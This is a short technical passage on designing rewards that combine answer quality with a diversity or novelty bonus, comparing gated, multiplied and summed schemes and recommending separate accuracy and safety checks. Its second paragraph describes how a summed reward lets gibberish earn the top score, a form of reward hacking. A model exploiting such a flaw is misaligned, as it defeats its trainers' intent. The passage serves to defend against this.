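A gate can also magnify a small error in the quality score. If the muddled ghost story's quality score rose from 0.59 to 0.61, its gated reward would jump from 0.59 to 1.51, slightly more than the best story's. Multiplying quality by diversity instead would raise its reward only from 0.53 to 0.55. Phasing in the diversity credit gradually as quality improves would reduce the jump, but would give some credit to weaker responses.

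Gates are still useful despite this objection. If the reward is a plain sum of quality and novelty, and novelty has a large enough weight, gibberish can get the highest reward even when the quality score correctly rates it as worthless. A gate prevents this unless the quality score is wrong, and such an error is much harder to cause in mathematics than in fiction, provided the check covers everything that earns the bonus.

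A quality gate screens out false or unsafe answers only if its score measures accuracy and safety. *Forty Shades of Blue* warns that its method could produce answers that are more varied but misleading or unsafe, especially in medicine and law, and suggests combining it with verification and safeguards for each field. A developer could require a response to pass separate accuracy and safety checks before it earns any novelty reward, so that a high style score could not make up for a dangerous instruction.
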